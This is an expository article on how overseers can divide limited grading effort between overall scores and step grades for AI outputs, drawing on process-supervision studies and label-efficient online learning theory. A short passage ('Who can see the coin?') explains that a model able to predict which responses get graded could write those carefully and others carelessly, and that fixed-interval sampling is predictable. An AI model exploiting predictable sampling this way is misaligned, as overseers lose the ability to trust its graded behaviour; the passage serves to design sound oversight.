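# Choosing which steps of a model's output to grade when feedback is limited

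## What can an overseer grade, and what does each kind of grade cost?

Developers train and check AI models partly using judgments of their outputs. The person or trusted model that supplies these judgments is the *overseer*. The overseer can simply read a short answer and say whether it is good. A longer response might be a proof, a program, or the log of an agent that took forty actions. The overseer can give it an *overall score*, a single judgment of the whole response, or a *step grade*, a judgment of one separately gradable part, such as a line of the proof or one action of the agent. Grading every step shows where a response went wrong, but usually takes much longer than giving one overall score. Overseers' time is limited, so someone has to decide how to divide it, and one option is to grade only some of the steps. Researchers have studied this problem both through experiments with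 language models and through online learning, a branch of theory about learners that make repeated decisions on incomplete feedback.

A school arithmetic problem shows the difference. In a class of 30 students, 20 scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. What was the average? *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a failed attempt by a fine-tuned GPT-4, which gets this problem right 93.5% of the time. The attempt has 14 steps, counting each sentence as one. By step 5 the model has the correct expression for the total, 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. In step 7 it tries to simplify this and gets 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100, which in effect changes one student's score from 100 to 80. The arithmetic after that is accurate but uses the wrong expression, so the model gets a total of 2,500 and an average of 83.33. The correct total is 2,520 and the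 correct average is 84.

An overseer with an answer key can give this solution an overall score in seconds, and the score is "wrong". A learner that sees only this score can't tell from this one solution which of the 14 steps caused the failure. A full set of step grades would show that steps 1 to 6 are correct and that the mistake is at step 7. If the overseer instead grades three steps at random, the chance that step 7 is among them is 3 in 14, or about 21%. If the three are steps 2, 5 and 10, all may well pass, because step 10 only adds up 1,680, 720 and 100, and does so correctly. The learner would then have three good grades for a solution that failed. Those grades have some value, because steps 2 and 5 are correct and random grading over many solutions catches errors at the rate at which they occur. But on any single solution, random grades can easily miss the mistake.

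Researchers use the term *outcome supervision* for training on overall scores or final answers, and *process supervision* for training on step grades. Lightman and colleagues apply the terms to reward models, which learn to predict the overseer's grade and can then be used to rank candidate solutions or steer further training. A *process reward model* predicts step grades. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues paid people to label each step positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The neutral label is presumably for steps like step 9 of the class-average solution, which observes that one could do the arithmetic in one's head or use a calculator. Outcome supervision needed no people, since a program could compare each final answer with the key. Unlike a careful reader giving an overall score, the program will pass any solution with the right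 answer, even if the reasoning is bad.

### Rounds, losses and what the learner sees

Neu and Bartók (2015), in *Importance Weighting Without Importance Weights*, set out the standard protocol for choices that have several parts. Play runs over $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks a set of components from a menu of $d$, at most $m$ of them, which one can write as a vector $V_t$ of zeros and ones. The environment meanwhile fixes a loss between 0 and 1 for every component on the menu, $\ell_t$. The learner's *loss* for the round is the sum over the components it picked, $V_t \cdot \ell_t$. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

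$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t \cdot \ell_t \;-\; \min_{v} \sum_{t=1}^{T} v \cdot \ell_t$$

To fit the class-average problem into this setup, suppose the model has two ways of writing each of its 14 steps, so that $d = 28$ and $m = 14$. At step 7 the two ways are the faulty rearrangement and plain multiplication. A wrong step has loss 1 and a right step has loss 0. If we count only the slip itself, the printed solution has loss 1, and the same solution with plain multiplication at step 7 has loss 0. If that second solution is also the best fixed choice over all the rounds, this round adds 1 to the regret.

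What the learner sees at the end of the round depends on the feedback:

- With *full-information feedback* it sees all 28 losses, including those of the 14 steps it did not write.
- With *semi-bandit feedback* it sees the 14 losses of the steps it did write. This is what a full set of step grades provides.
- With *bandit feedback* it sees one number, the total loss of 1. This is the counterpart of an overall score.

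Bandit and semi-bandit feedback differ only when an output has more than one part. In the classic bandit problem, the learner picks a single option per round ($m = 1$), so the total loss equals the component loss.

In this protocol, the learner gets semi-bandit feedback every round at no cost, but an overseer's judgments have a cost and don't come every round. A *query* is a paid request for a judgment, and the *budget* is the most that all the queries together may cost. An overseer who grades three of the 14 steps gives the learner less than semi-bandit feedback, but more than bandit feedback in one respect, because the learner knows which step each grade belongs to. There are fairly exact theoretical results on how much regret a learner must accept if it queries rarely.

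The translation is imperfect in two ways. "The best fixed choice" makes sense for a driver who takes the same route to work each morning, but less for a model that faces a new problem every round, where "choice" has to mean something like a way of working. The second problem is more serious. Neu and Bartók let the losses depend on what the learner did in earlier rounds, but within a round the environment fixes them without regard to the current pick, so a component has the same loss whatever else the learner picks with it. In an argument, though, the quality of one step can depend on another. Whether step 8 of the class-average solution is any good, for example, depends on what one thinks of step 7.

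### From step quality to overall quality

The information an overall score gives about the steps depends on how their quality combines into the quality of the whole, and more than one rule is plausible.

The protocol above scores a solution by the *sum* of its faults. The class-average solution has one fault in 14 steps, so an accurate overall score would be one. This tells the learner how many faults there are but not where they are. Partial-credit marking is roughly similar, although real mark schemes rarely weigh all faults equally. For example, the mathematicians who graded university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) used a scale on which a fundamental logical failure lowered a proof's score to 0.25, while a lapse of exposition lowered it only to 0.9.

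A second rule, used in competition mathematics, is that *every step must be right* for a solution to pass. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Hard2Verify*, where experts graded the proofs of three leading models on recent Olympiad problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. If each of 14 steps is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all 14 are right with probability 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Lightman and colleagues score solutions this way, by multiplying the step probabilities that their reward model predicts. They also tried using the lowest step probability, which does not penalise long solutions, but it made little difference (77.6% of test problems solved, against 78.2% with the product). Under this rule, a pass gives the learner much more information than a fail, because a pass means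 that all 14 steps are right and a fail means only that there is an error somewhere. On hard problems, where most solutions contain an error, the learner could have guessed that without the grade.

Another kind of grade is the *noisy thumbs up or down*. The overseer forms an impression of the whole solution and gives a binary verdict that usually, but not always, reflects its quality. One convenient model sets the probability of a thumbs up to $1/(1+e^{-(2-3L)})$, where $L$ is the number of wrong steps and the constants 2 and 3 are arbitrary. With these values, a flawless solution gets a thumbs up 88% of the time, and a solution with one error still gets one 27% of the time. A thumbs down is therefore about six times as likely after one error as after none, which makes it evidence of an error but not proof.

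It is hard to know how noisy real overseers are. The judges who marked whole proofs as correct or incorrect for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) flagged fewer than 3% of them as uncertain, but a judge can be sure and still be wrong. Labels for individual steps can be noisy too. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who agreed with the researchers' own step labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test.

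### Grades after the first error

Steps 8 to 14 of the class-average solution are hard to grade because they follow an error. Step 13, for example, correctly divides 2,500 by 30 to get 83.33, but the result is wrong as a claim about the class. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the correctness of steps after an error as "genuinely difficult to define". They avoid the question by following a convention of labelling steps only up to and including the first wrong one. A solution's labels are therefore all ones, or ones followed by a single zero. The class-average solution gets six ones and a zero, and steps 8 to 14 get no label.

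Lightman and colleagues follow the same convention, and in the main phase of their data collection a labeller's task ended at the first negative step. One reason is that this makes it easier to compare outcome and process supervision fairly. For a correct solution, both show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that a mistake exists, and process supervision that stops at the first error adds only that error's location. The other reason is labelling effort. They point out that, without an answer key, judging whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake, so both kinds of supervision take the same work.

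Pandit and colleagues instead had their experts grade every step and count any step built on an earlier error as an error itself. In the example from their instructions, the first step claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and the second adds 5 to get 8, so both are wrong. This rule gives every step a definite grade, but it fails steps whose only fault is that they rely on an earlier error. It also makes a sampled step harder to grade, because an overseer who wants to pass step 10 has to be satisfied that everything it relies on is correct.

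Reasoning models give another reason to label past the first error, because they go back over their own work. A later step may repair the error, and a labeller who has already stopped will not record the repair. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had people mark all the errors in such transcripts, as well as the places where the model reconsidered. About 68% of the reconsiderations were useless, but roughly a third helped. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) covers process reward models for this kind of reasoning, and the benchmark in *VisualPRM* (2025), for problems with images, also requires finding every wrong step. First-error labelling is still in use, however. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of logic and science problems, three annotators per solution looked for the first wrong step. The project discarded about 15%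 of its solutions, either because the annotators could not reach a majority or because they approved reasoning that had led to a wrong answer.

All of this assumes that people can agree on where the error is, and for agents they may not. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read long, failed agent runs and named the step at the root of the failure. When two students read the same run, they named the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. The root of a failure is not quite the same as the first error, but it is no easier to define. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports much better agreement on its own labels, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.78 and 0.94. But both annotators worked from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more alike.

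### A simple model of the cost

Suppose an overseer takes $r$ minutes to open and read an output, $w$ more minutes to give it an overall score, and $s$ more minutes to grade each step. An output with an overall score then takes $r + w$ minutes in total, and an output with $k$ graded steps takes $r + ks$. The overseer spends the $r$ minutes only once per output, however many steps they grade.

The running example uses 20-step outputs, $r = 2$, $w = 4$, $s = 1$, and a budget of 6,600 minutes (110 hours). These numbers are illustrative.

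| What the overseer does with each output | Minutes per output | Outputs covered | Judgments bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 6 | 1,100 | 1,100 overall scores |
| Grades all 20 steps | 22 | 300 | 6,000 step grades |
| Grades 5 steps | 7 | 942 | 4,710 step grades |
| Grades 1 step | 3 | 2,200 | 2,200 step grades |

In this cost model, grading a single step on its own takes 3 minutes, while grading every step of an output takes 1.1 minutes per step. In the same total time, grading one step per output therefore covers about seven times as many outputs as full grading, but produces only a little over a third as many grades. Which is better depends on whether the learner is more limited by the number of outputs or the number of grades, which the cost model doesn't cover.

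It simplifies by treating a step grade as a local judgment (does this step follow from what came before it?) and by keeping $s$ the same at every position. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, $s$ would rise along the solution, because to grade a step the overseer must also check the earlier steps it depends on.

It also assumes that overall scores take little time, which is fair only if the overseer has something to check against, such as an answer key or a test suite, or is content with an impression. If each of 20 steps is wrong with probability 0.05, independently, an overseer who stops at the first mistake, as in the remark by Lightman and colleagues, grades 12.8 steps on average. Each output then takes about 14.8 minutes, and the budget covers about 445 outputs. Without something to check against, a careful overall verdict takes the same 12.8 checks, so the budget covers about 445 overall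 scores instead of 1,100. There is no reason to collect overall scores in that case, because the same work also finds the location of the first error, which an overall score leaves out.

### What people have measured

Published figures on how long step grading takes are patchy, and the fullest come from Pandit and colleagues. An average response took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the slowest took up to 4 hours. Their 200 responses contain 1,860 steps, so the first round of grading averaged just under 10 minutes a step. Most of the 52 annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or something close to it. They also had the official solutions, so a reference answer evidently does not make step grading quick when the mathematics is hard.

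He and colleagues report a cost of about $15 per annotated solution, or about 94 cents per section, since solutions average 16 sections. Each section groups the steps that handle one sub-task. They adopted sections because the raw transcripts had too many steps for people to go through one at a time. The $15 covers grading each section as right or wrong and recording whether it was useful and whether it changed strategy.

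Annotation times for agent runs are given per run. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) spent about 20 minutes on a customer-service run and 30 on a data-analysis run, but they were reviewing errors that model judges had already flagged, which is less work than grading each action afresh. *MAADBench* (2026) collects figures from earlier datasets. In one, the first annotator took 35 minutes per run and four rounds of checking took 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 person-minutes, or about $38 at $20 an hour. Another needed 84.3 person-hours for 184 runs, which works out to 27.5 minutes per run for all three annotators combined, although *MAADBench* reports it as 27.5 minutes per annotator. *Failure as a Process*, which covers 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps in total, describes purely manual annotation as "prohibitively expensive" and uses a model to write the first draft of the annotations.

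Other projects published totals or wages that do not convert into a price per step. The grading for *QEDBENCH* took 48 experts more than 1,000 hours. Checking machine-written step annotations for *MM-THEBench* (2026), a test of models that reason about images, took about 120 person-hours. *VisualPRM* gives a labour cost of about $37 per person-day. Over an eight-hour day, that is less than a quarter of the hourly rate that *MAADBench* assumes. Such a large difference in wages is a good reason to keep budgets in minutes. Lightman and colleagues, whose step labels are the best known, call human feedback costly but give neither a time nor a price per label.

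When the overseer is itself a model, the natural way to measure its work is in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates one at a time. Duan and colleagues estimate that labelling the training data for two earlier process reward models took more than 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) generated tokens for one and 2³² (about 4 billion) for the other.

None of these figures separates reading from scoring, so there is no measured value for $r$, $w$ or $s$ alone. The running example's 22 minutes for a fully graded output is in the range that annotators report for agent runs, at least when a model has already flagged the likely errors. It is far too low for Olympiad proofs. With $s = 10$ and the rest unchanged, the same 110 hours would cover 550 outputs with one graded step each, or only 32 fully graded ones.

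## How much worse does a learner do when it may ask for only a few labels?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 automatic checkers, each of which predicts whether the overseer would pass a response. Responses arrive one at a time, 10,000 in all, and for each one the developer picks a checker and acts on its prediction. The developer can also query the overseer for an overall score. One score is enough to tell which of the 1,000 checkers were right about that response, including the 999 the developer didn't pick. The developer therefore gets full-information feedback in rounds with a query and no feedback in the others. This problem is called *label-efficient prediction*, where the checkers are called *experts* and the overseer's answer is called the *label*.

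With all 10,000 labels, a standard algorithm guarantees an average regret of at most 0.037 per response. With 1,000 labels, this bound rises to 0.118, about three times as high. Below, $N$ is the number of experts, $n$ is the number of rounds (called $T$ in the earlier protocol) and $m$ is the number of queries.

### When one expert is always right

Helmbold and Panizza (1997), in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, introduced the problem in a simple form, where one expert is always right and the learner knows this but doesn't know which expert it is. They studied the problem because documents and speech recordings are easy to collect in bulk, but labelling them correctly takes human expertise. They counted a mistake only when the learner predicts wrongly without asking for the label, because a learner who asks may be able to wait for the answer before acting.

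If one of the $N$ experts is perfect, the learner can discard any expert that a label contradicts. The classic halving algorithm follows the majority of the surviving experts and asks for the label whenever they disagree. If mistakes count only on rounds where the learner doesn't ask, this algorithm makes none, but it can need as many as $N-1$ labels. To use at most $m$ labels on average over $n$ rounds, the learner can instead ask with probability $m/n$ whenever the survivors disagree. Each time it asks and the majority is wrong, it discards at least half of the survivors. This can happen at most $\log_2 N$ times, or about 10 times for 1,000 experts, and the learner makes an average of at most $n/m - 1$ mistakes before each one. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $(n-m)\log_2 N / m$. With 1,000 experts, $m = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this bound is about 90 mistakes.

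Helmbold and Panizza also proved a lower bound for algorithms that follow the majority. If such an algorithm asks for at most $m \le N/3$ labels on average, an adversary can force it to make at least $2n/(9m)$ mistakes on average. The adversary divides the rounds into $3m$ blocks and has a different expert dissent from the rest in each block. One of these dissenters, chosen at random, is the perfect expert. The learner has at most a one-in-three chance of querying during the block in which the perfect expert dissents, and if it doesn't, it gets every round of that block wrong. With 300 queries, the lower bound is about 7 mistakes and the upper bound about 322. Both bounds fall roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

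A learner could do better than asking for labels at random with a fixed probability by asking more often when the experts with no observed mistakes are evenly split. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, by Castro, Hellström and van Erven, extends this idea to the case where no expert is perfect.

### When every expert makes mistakes

Real checkers all make errors, and one that was wrong yesterday may still be the best available. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, therefore compared the learner with the best fixed expert, however good or bad it is. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, gives the algorithm in this form:

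1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon = m/n$.
4. On heads, query the label and work out the loss $\ell_i$ of every expert $i$. Multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i/\varepsilon}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.
5. On tails, leave the weights alone.

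The division by $\varepsilon$ in step 4 is *importance weighting*. The learner in effect replaces the true loss with an estimate $\tilde\ell_i$, which equals $\ell_i/\varepsilon$ on heads and 0 on tails. Its expected value over the coin flip is

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = \ell_i .$$

With 1,000 queries in 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the learner sees each error with probability 0.1 and counts each one it sees as ten. The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate is far off. Its expected square is $\varepsilon(\ell_i/\varepsilon)^2 = \ell_i^2/\varepsilon$, which can be as high as 10, compared with at most 1 when the learner sees every label. The guarantee is worse because of this extra noise.

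The best learning rate for these numbers is about 0.0118, so a checker loses about 11% of its weight each time a label shows it was wrong. If one checker is wrong on 10% of the labelled responses and another on 20%, then after 1,000 labels the second has less than a hundred-thousandth of the first one's weight.

The learner also doesn't need to pick a new expert every round. A "lazy" version keeps the same expert until the next query, so it changes experts at most once per query. The same bound holds for this version if the environment fixes all the outcomes in advance. A developer could therefore leave a system unchanged between grades.

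### Deriving the bound

The proof tracks the total weight of all the experts, $W_t$, which starts at $W_0 = N$. Let $\tilde L_j$ be the total estimated loss of expert $j$. The final total can't be smaller than the final weight of any one expert, which is $e^{-\eta \tilde L_j}$, so

$$\ln\frac{W_n}{W_0} \ge -\eta \tilde L_j - \ln N .$$

The total weight also has to fall whenever the experts that the learner favours do badly. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the probability that the learner picks expert $i$ in round $t$. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$, and $\ln(1+x) \le x$,

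$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \ln \sum_i p_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_{i,t}} \le -\eta\sum_i p_{i,t}\,\tilde\ell_{i,t} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_{i,t}\,\tilde\ell_{i,t}^{\,2} .$$

Adding this up over all the rounds, combining it with the first inequality and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\sum_{t,i} p_{i,t}\,\tilde\ell_{i,t} - \tilde L_j \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t,i} p_{i,t}\,\tilde\ell_{i,t}^{\,2} .$$

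Now take expectations. The estimates are right on average, so the left side becomes the expected regret against expert $j$. On the right, each round contributes at most $1/\varepsilon = n/m$ to the sum of squares, so

$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n^2}{2m} .$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the learner adapts slowly, while a large $\eta$ makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to noisy estimates. The best value, $\eta = \sqrt{2m\ln N}/n$, makes the two terms equal and gives the bound

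$$n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}} .$$

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound on total regret is 372 with every label, 1,175 with 1,000 labels and 3,717 with 100. The 110-hour budget in the earlier example is enough for 1,100 overall scores, which would give an average regret of at most 0.112 per response.

The bound on average regret, $\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$, doesn't depend on $n$, so a thousand labels give the same guarantee per response for a million responses as for ten thousand, although the bound on total regret is larger. Halving the average bound takes four times as many labels. With a thousand labels, going from a thousand experts to a million only raises it from 0.118 to 0.166.

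These are worst-case figures, and the learner may do much better. The guarantee itself is weak, since it allows the learner to be wrong on nearly 22% of responses when the best checker is wrong on 10%. If the best expert has a small total loss $L^*$, a more careful analysis gives a bound of order $\sqrt{nL^*\ln(Nn)/m} + n\ln(Nn)/m$. When $L^*$ is zero, only the second term remains, and it falls as $1/m$, as in Helmbold and Panizza's problem.

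The learner can also exceed its limit of $m$ queries. When the coin lands heads with probability $\varepsilon = m/n$, the learner makes $m$ queries on average, and about half the time it makes more. *Prediction Learning and Games* fixes this by making heads slightly less likely. To stay within 1,000 queries and meet a regret bound with 95% probability overall, the learner aims for about 906 queries. The bound for this version has the same form but much larger constants, and here it is about 0.80 per round, which is close to no guarantee.

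### Could a cleverer learner do better?

In the worst case, a better learner could improve the regret bound by only a constant factor. The lower bound comes from a guessing problem with two experts, one that always says yes and one that always says no. The true answer is yes with probability either 50.8% or 49.2%, the same in every round, and the learner doesn't know which. After 1,000 labels, it still has at least a 28% chance of favouring the wrong expert, which raises its expected loss by 0.016 per round. With $m$ labels over $n$ rounds, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, and any learner's expected regret is at least $0.14\,n/\sqrt m$.

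For more experts, with $N$ a power of two, the lower bound is about $0.038\,n\sqrt{\log_2 N/m}$. It depends on $n$, $m$ and $N$ in the same way as the upper bound, which is what "matching" means in this literature, but the constants are far apart. With 1,024 experts, 1,000 queries and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is 38 and the upper bound is 1,177.

The lower bound holds for every method of deciding when to ask for a label, not only for choosing at random. A learner that targets its queries can do better on easier problems, but no targeting method improves the worst-case rate.

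### Slightly more than logarithmically many queries

If the learner knows $n$ in advance and cares only about expected regret, average regret goes to zero however slowly the number of queries $m$ grows, because $\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$ goes to zero as $m$ goes to infinity. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee, *Hannan consistency*, which means that average regret goes to zero with probability 1 as play continues without a fixed end. They showed that a number of queries growing just faster than logarithmically in $n$ is enough.

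In the textbook's proof, the learner restarts the algorithm in epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, so there are about $\log_2 n$ epochs by round $n$. The learner allows epoch $r$ to fail with probability $1/(1+r)^2$, which ensures that only finitely many epochs fail. This adds a $\ln r$ to the regret bound, and the number of queries in epoch $r$ must grow faster than $\ln r$ to cancel it. Since $r$ is about $\log n$, each epoch needs slightly more than $\log\log n$ queries, for a total of slightly more than $\log n \cdot \log\log n$. An earlier version of the work, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), had a second factor of $\ln\ln n$ in this total.

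In base 2, $\log n\cdot\log\log n$ is about 50 for 10,000 rounds and only 86 for a million. This doesn't mean that 50 labels are enough for 10,000 responses. With 1,000 experts and 50 labels, the bound on expected regret is 0.53 per round, so even if the best checker is good, the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner will beat a fair coin. The result describes long-run growth and is little help in deciding how many labels to buy for a project of a given size.

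### Paying for each query

So far $m$ has been a fixed allowance. Suppose instead that each query costs $c$, in the same units as the losses, so that $c = 1$ means a query costs as much as one wrong verdict. The learner then wants to minimise

$$cm + n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}} .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

$$m = n^{2/3}\left(\frac{\ln N}{2c^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{total} = 3\,n^{2/3}\left(\frac{c\ln N}{2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

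At this point the regret bound is exactly twice the amount spent on queries. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds:

| Price of a query | Queries | Spent on queries | Regret bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,257 | 326 | 651 | 977 |
| 1 | 702 | 702 | 1,403 | 2,105 |
| 10 | 151 | 1,512 | 3,023 | 4,535 |

If the price per query rises a hundredfold, the number of queries falls by a factor of about 22 and the total rises by a factor of 4.6. Above a price of about 107, the total exceeds 10,000, which is the most a learner can lose by never querying, so the guarantee no longer justifies any queries.

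Over $n$ responses, regret grows as $\sqrt n$ when labels are free. When the learner pays for each label, the total of regret and label costs grows as $n^{2/3}$. With 100 times as many responses, regret with free labels is 10 times as large, and the total with paid labels is about 22 times as large. In both cases, the average per response still falls as $n$ grows.

The example has one favourable feature, which is that one query reveals the losses of all 1,000 experts. If the options were 1,000 ways of writing a response, the overseer would have to grade each response separately. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), by Seldin and co-authors, covers this case. In each round the learner picks one of $N$ options and may observe any number of them, at a price of $c$ each. The regret, including what the learner pays, is of order

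$$(cN\ln N)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3} + \sqrt{n\ln N} ,$$

and their lower bounds show that this is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is what one gets by replacing $c$ with $cN$ in the total above, since that is the price of seeing a whole round. With $c = 1$ and 10 options, the formula for the total gives about 3,140. With 1,000 options it gives about 21,000, which guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds.

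Seldin and co-authors also consider a learner that may consult only $M$ of the $N$ experts in each round, and obtain regret of order $\sqrt{(N/M)\,n\ln N}$. The label-efficient bound has the same form, with $n/m$ in place of $N/M$. Up to constants, seeing a tenth of the experts in every round therefore gives the same regret bound as seeing all of them in a tenth of the rounds. It isn't obvious that the same holds for queries on single steps, where the learner wants the sum over the steps.

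*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the learner can pay to see the reward of the option it chose, but not of the others. The paper connects this problem to scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems when human judgment is too expensive to apply everywhere. It proves that regret must grow at least as fast as $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$. A simple method reaches this rate by running an ordinary bandit algorithm, buying the first $m$ labels, and then buying no more. The best $m$ comes from the same kind of minimisation as above. A second algorithm stops early if two options are so close that telling them apart would cost more than choosing the wrong one.

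Requesting all the labels at the start works because Tucker and colleagues assume that each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. If that distribution changes after the last query, the learner cannot detect the change. Label-efficient prediction does not assume a fixed distribution, so the learner has to spread its queries over the whole period.

An earlier difficulty with regret was that "the best fixed choice" means little for a model that faces a new problem every round. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, go some way towards solving it. In their setting the learner first sees a context, which is a list of $d$ numbers describing the current case, and the expected loss of each option is a linear function of those numbers. They compare the learner with the best rule for choosing an option from the context. With $K$ options,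 the leading term in the regret is

$$(cKd\log K)^{1/3}\,n^{2/3} ,$$

so the rate in $n$ is the same, and describing the case more fully costs a factor of $d^{1/3}$. If the relation between context and loss stays fixed and one option is clearly best in each context, the same algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically in $n$, because the learner becomes confident and almost stops buying. The guarantees require the learner to know exactly how often each context occurs. A developer would rarely know this about users' requests.

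### Slowly changing losses and best-action queries

The estimates are noisy because they count an unseen loss as zero and a seen one as $1/\varepsilon$ times its size. If losses change little from round to round, the learner can guess each loss from earlier ones and apply importance weighting only to the error in the guess. The estimate is then the guess itself on tails, and the guess plus the error divided by $\varepsilon$ on heads. It is still right on average, but its noise depends on how wrong the guesses are. Let $Q$ be the sum over all rounds of the largest squared error among the experts. With suitable changes to the algorithm, the main term in the regret is of order $\sqrt{Q\,(n/m)\ln N}$, compared with $\sqrt{n\,(n/m)\ln N}$ in the basic analysis. If every guess is off by at most 0.1, this term is at least ten times smaller.

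Researchers first proved such results, called *quadratic-variation bounds*, for learners with free feedback, and later extended them to label-efficient prediction and related problems. These bounds would probably not help much with the checkers. A checker is either right or wrong about each response, so its loss jumps between 0 and 1 even if its accuracy never changes. The bounds are better suited to losses that already average over many judgments, such as a weekly error rate.

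Another way to get more from a query is to ask a better question. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) lets the learner ask, before it acts, which option is best in the current round. In the version closest to label-efficient prediction, the learner gets no feedback except in the rounds when it asks. With $m$ queries its regret is at most

$$2\min\left\{ n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}},\; \frac{n^2\ln N}{m^2} \right\},$$

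provided that $m$ is at least about $\sqrt{n\ln n/2}$, or 214 queries for 10,000 rounds. The second term falls much faster as $m$ grows. In each queried round the learner plays the best option for that round, so it does at least as well as the best fixed option and often better, and these gains offset losses elsewhere.

The advantage appears only when queries are fairly common. With 1,000 queries the bound is 1,382, which is worse than the 1,175 for ordinary queries because of its leading factor of 2. With 2,000 queries it is 345, compared with 831 for ordinary queries, and with 5,000 it is 55, compared with 526. To answer a query of this kind, an overseer must advise on a decision before anyone acts on it. This may take longer than grading a response afterwards, and the learner has to wait for the answer.

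### Who can see the coin?

All the label-efficient bounds assume that the environment chooses each outcome independently of the current coin flip. Its choice may depend on all the earlier flips and on everything the learner has done so far. If its choice can also depend on the current flip, the guarantee fails completely.

Suppose there are two checkers and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The first checker is right in every round with a query and wrong in every other round, and the second is the reverse. The first checker is right on every label the learner sees, so the learner soon follows it almost all the time. The learner is then wrong in about 9,000 of the 10,000 rounds, while the second checker is wrong in only about 1,000. The regret is about 8,000, but the bound for two experts and 1,000 queries is 372. The estimates are no longer right on average, because the losses in the queried rounds don't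 represent the rest.

With AI systems, the environment includes the model that writes the responses. If the model can predict which responses the overseer will grade, it could write those carefully and the rest carelessly, and still get good grades. The simplest protection is to flip the coin only after the response is finished. The overseer can then reveal which responses it graded, since the theorem allows for that. Grading every tenth response doesn't protect against this, because the model can predict which responses will be graded by counting them.

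An overseer who grades whatever looks interesting causes a milder problem, because nobody knows each response's probability of being graded, which is the number to divide by. Baudry and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the decision to observe feedback not favour cases where the feedback happens to be high or low. An overseer can still grade suspicious responses more often, as long as every response has some chance of being graded and someone records that chance.

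### One very bad error

A guarantee on regret limits the learner's total loss but not which errors make it up. An average regret of 0.118 over 10,000 responses could mean 1,175 more small errors than the best checker makes, or it could include approving the one response that deletes a customer's database. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the overseer has a 10% chance of grading that response, and in the standard protocol the grade comes after the learner has acted.

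Giving the disaster a larger loss doesn't help much. The bounds require losses between 0 and 1, so if a disaster is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, the disaster must have a loss of 1 and an ordinary error a loss of 0.001. The bound is still 1,175, but each unit is now a disaster, so the bound allows 1,175 disasters. High-probability bounds have the same weakness, because they limit how far the total can differ from its average, not how bad a single round can be.

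Regret is also relative to the best fixed choice. If all 1,000 checkers would have approved the deletion, a learner that approved it incurs no regret in that round.

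## What changes when the learner may ask for grades on single steps?

The overseer can grade all or only some of the steps in a 20-step output, whereas a checker's verdict has only one part to grade. Each grade also gives the learner less information about the options it didn't choose. One label showed which of 1,000 checkers were right, but a grade for step 7 is evidence only about the version of step 7 the model wrote.

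### An output as a path through a graph

The closest theory comes from network routing. In *The on-line shortest path problem under partial monitoring*, György, Linder and colleagues (2018) study a sender that picks a route across a network for each packet of data. Each link has a delay that can change from packet to packet, and the sender's loss is the sum of the delays along the route. They presented parts of this work in 2006, before most of the results below.

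A model's outputs can be represented the same way. Each link, or *edge*, is a step, and each *path* from the start of the graph to its end is a complete output. Suppose the model has two ways of writing each of 20 steps. The graph has 40 edges and 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. An ordinary bandit algorithm would treat every path as a separate option, and its regret bound would grow with the square root of the number of paths. But the paths overlap. Each way of writing step 7 appears in half of them, so a grade for it provides evidence about roughly half a million outputs.

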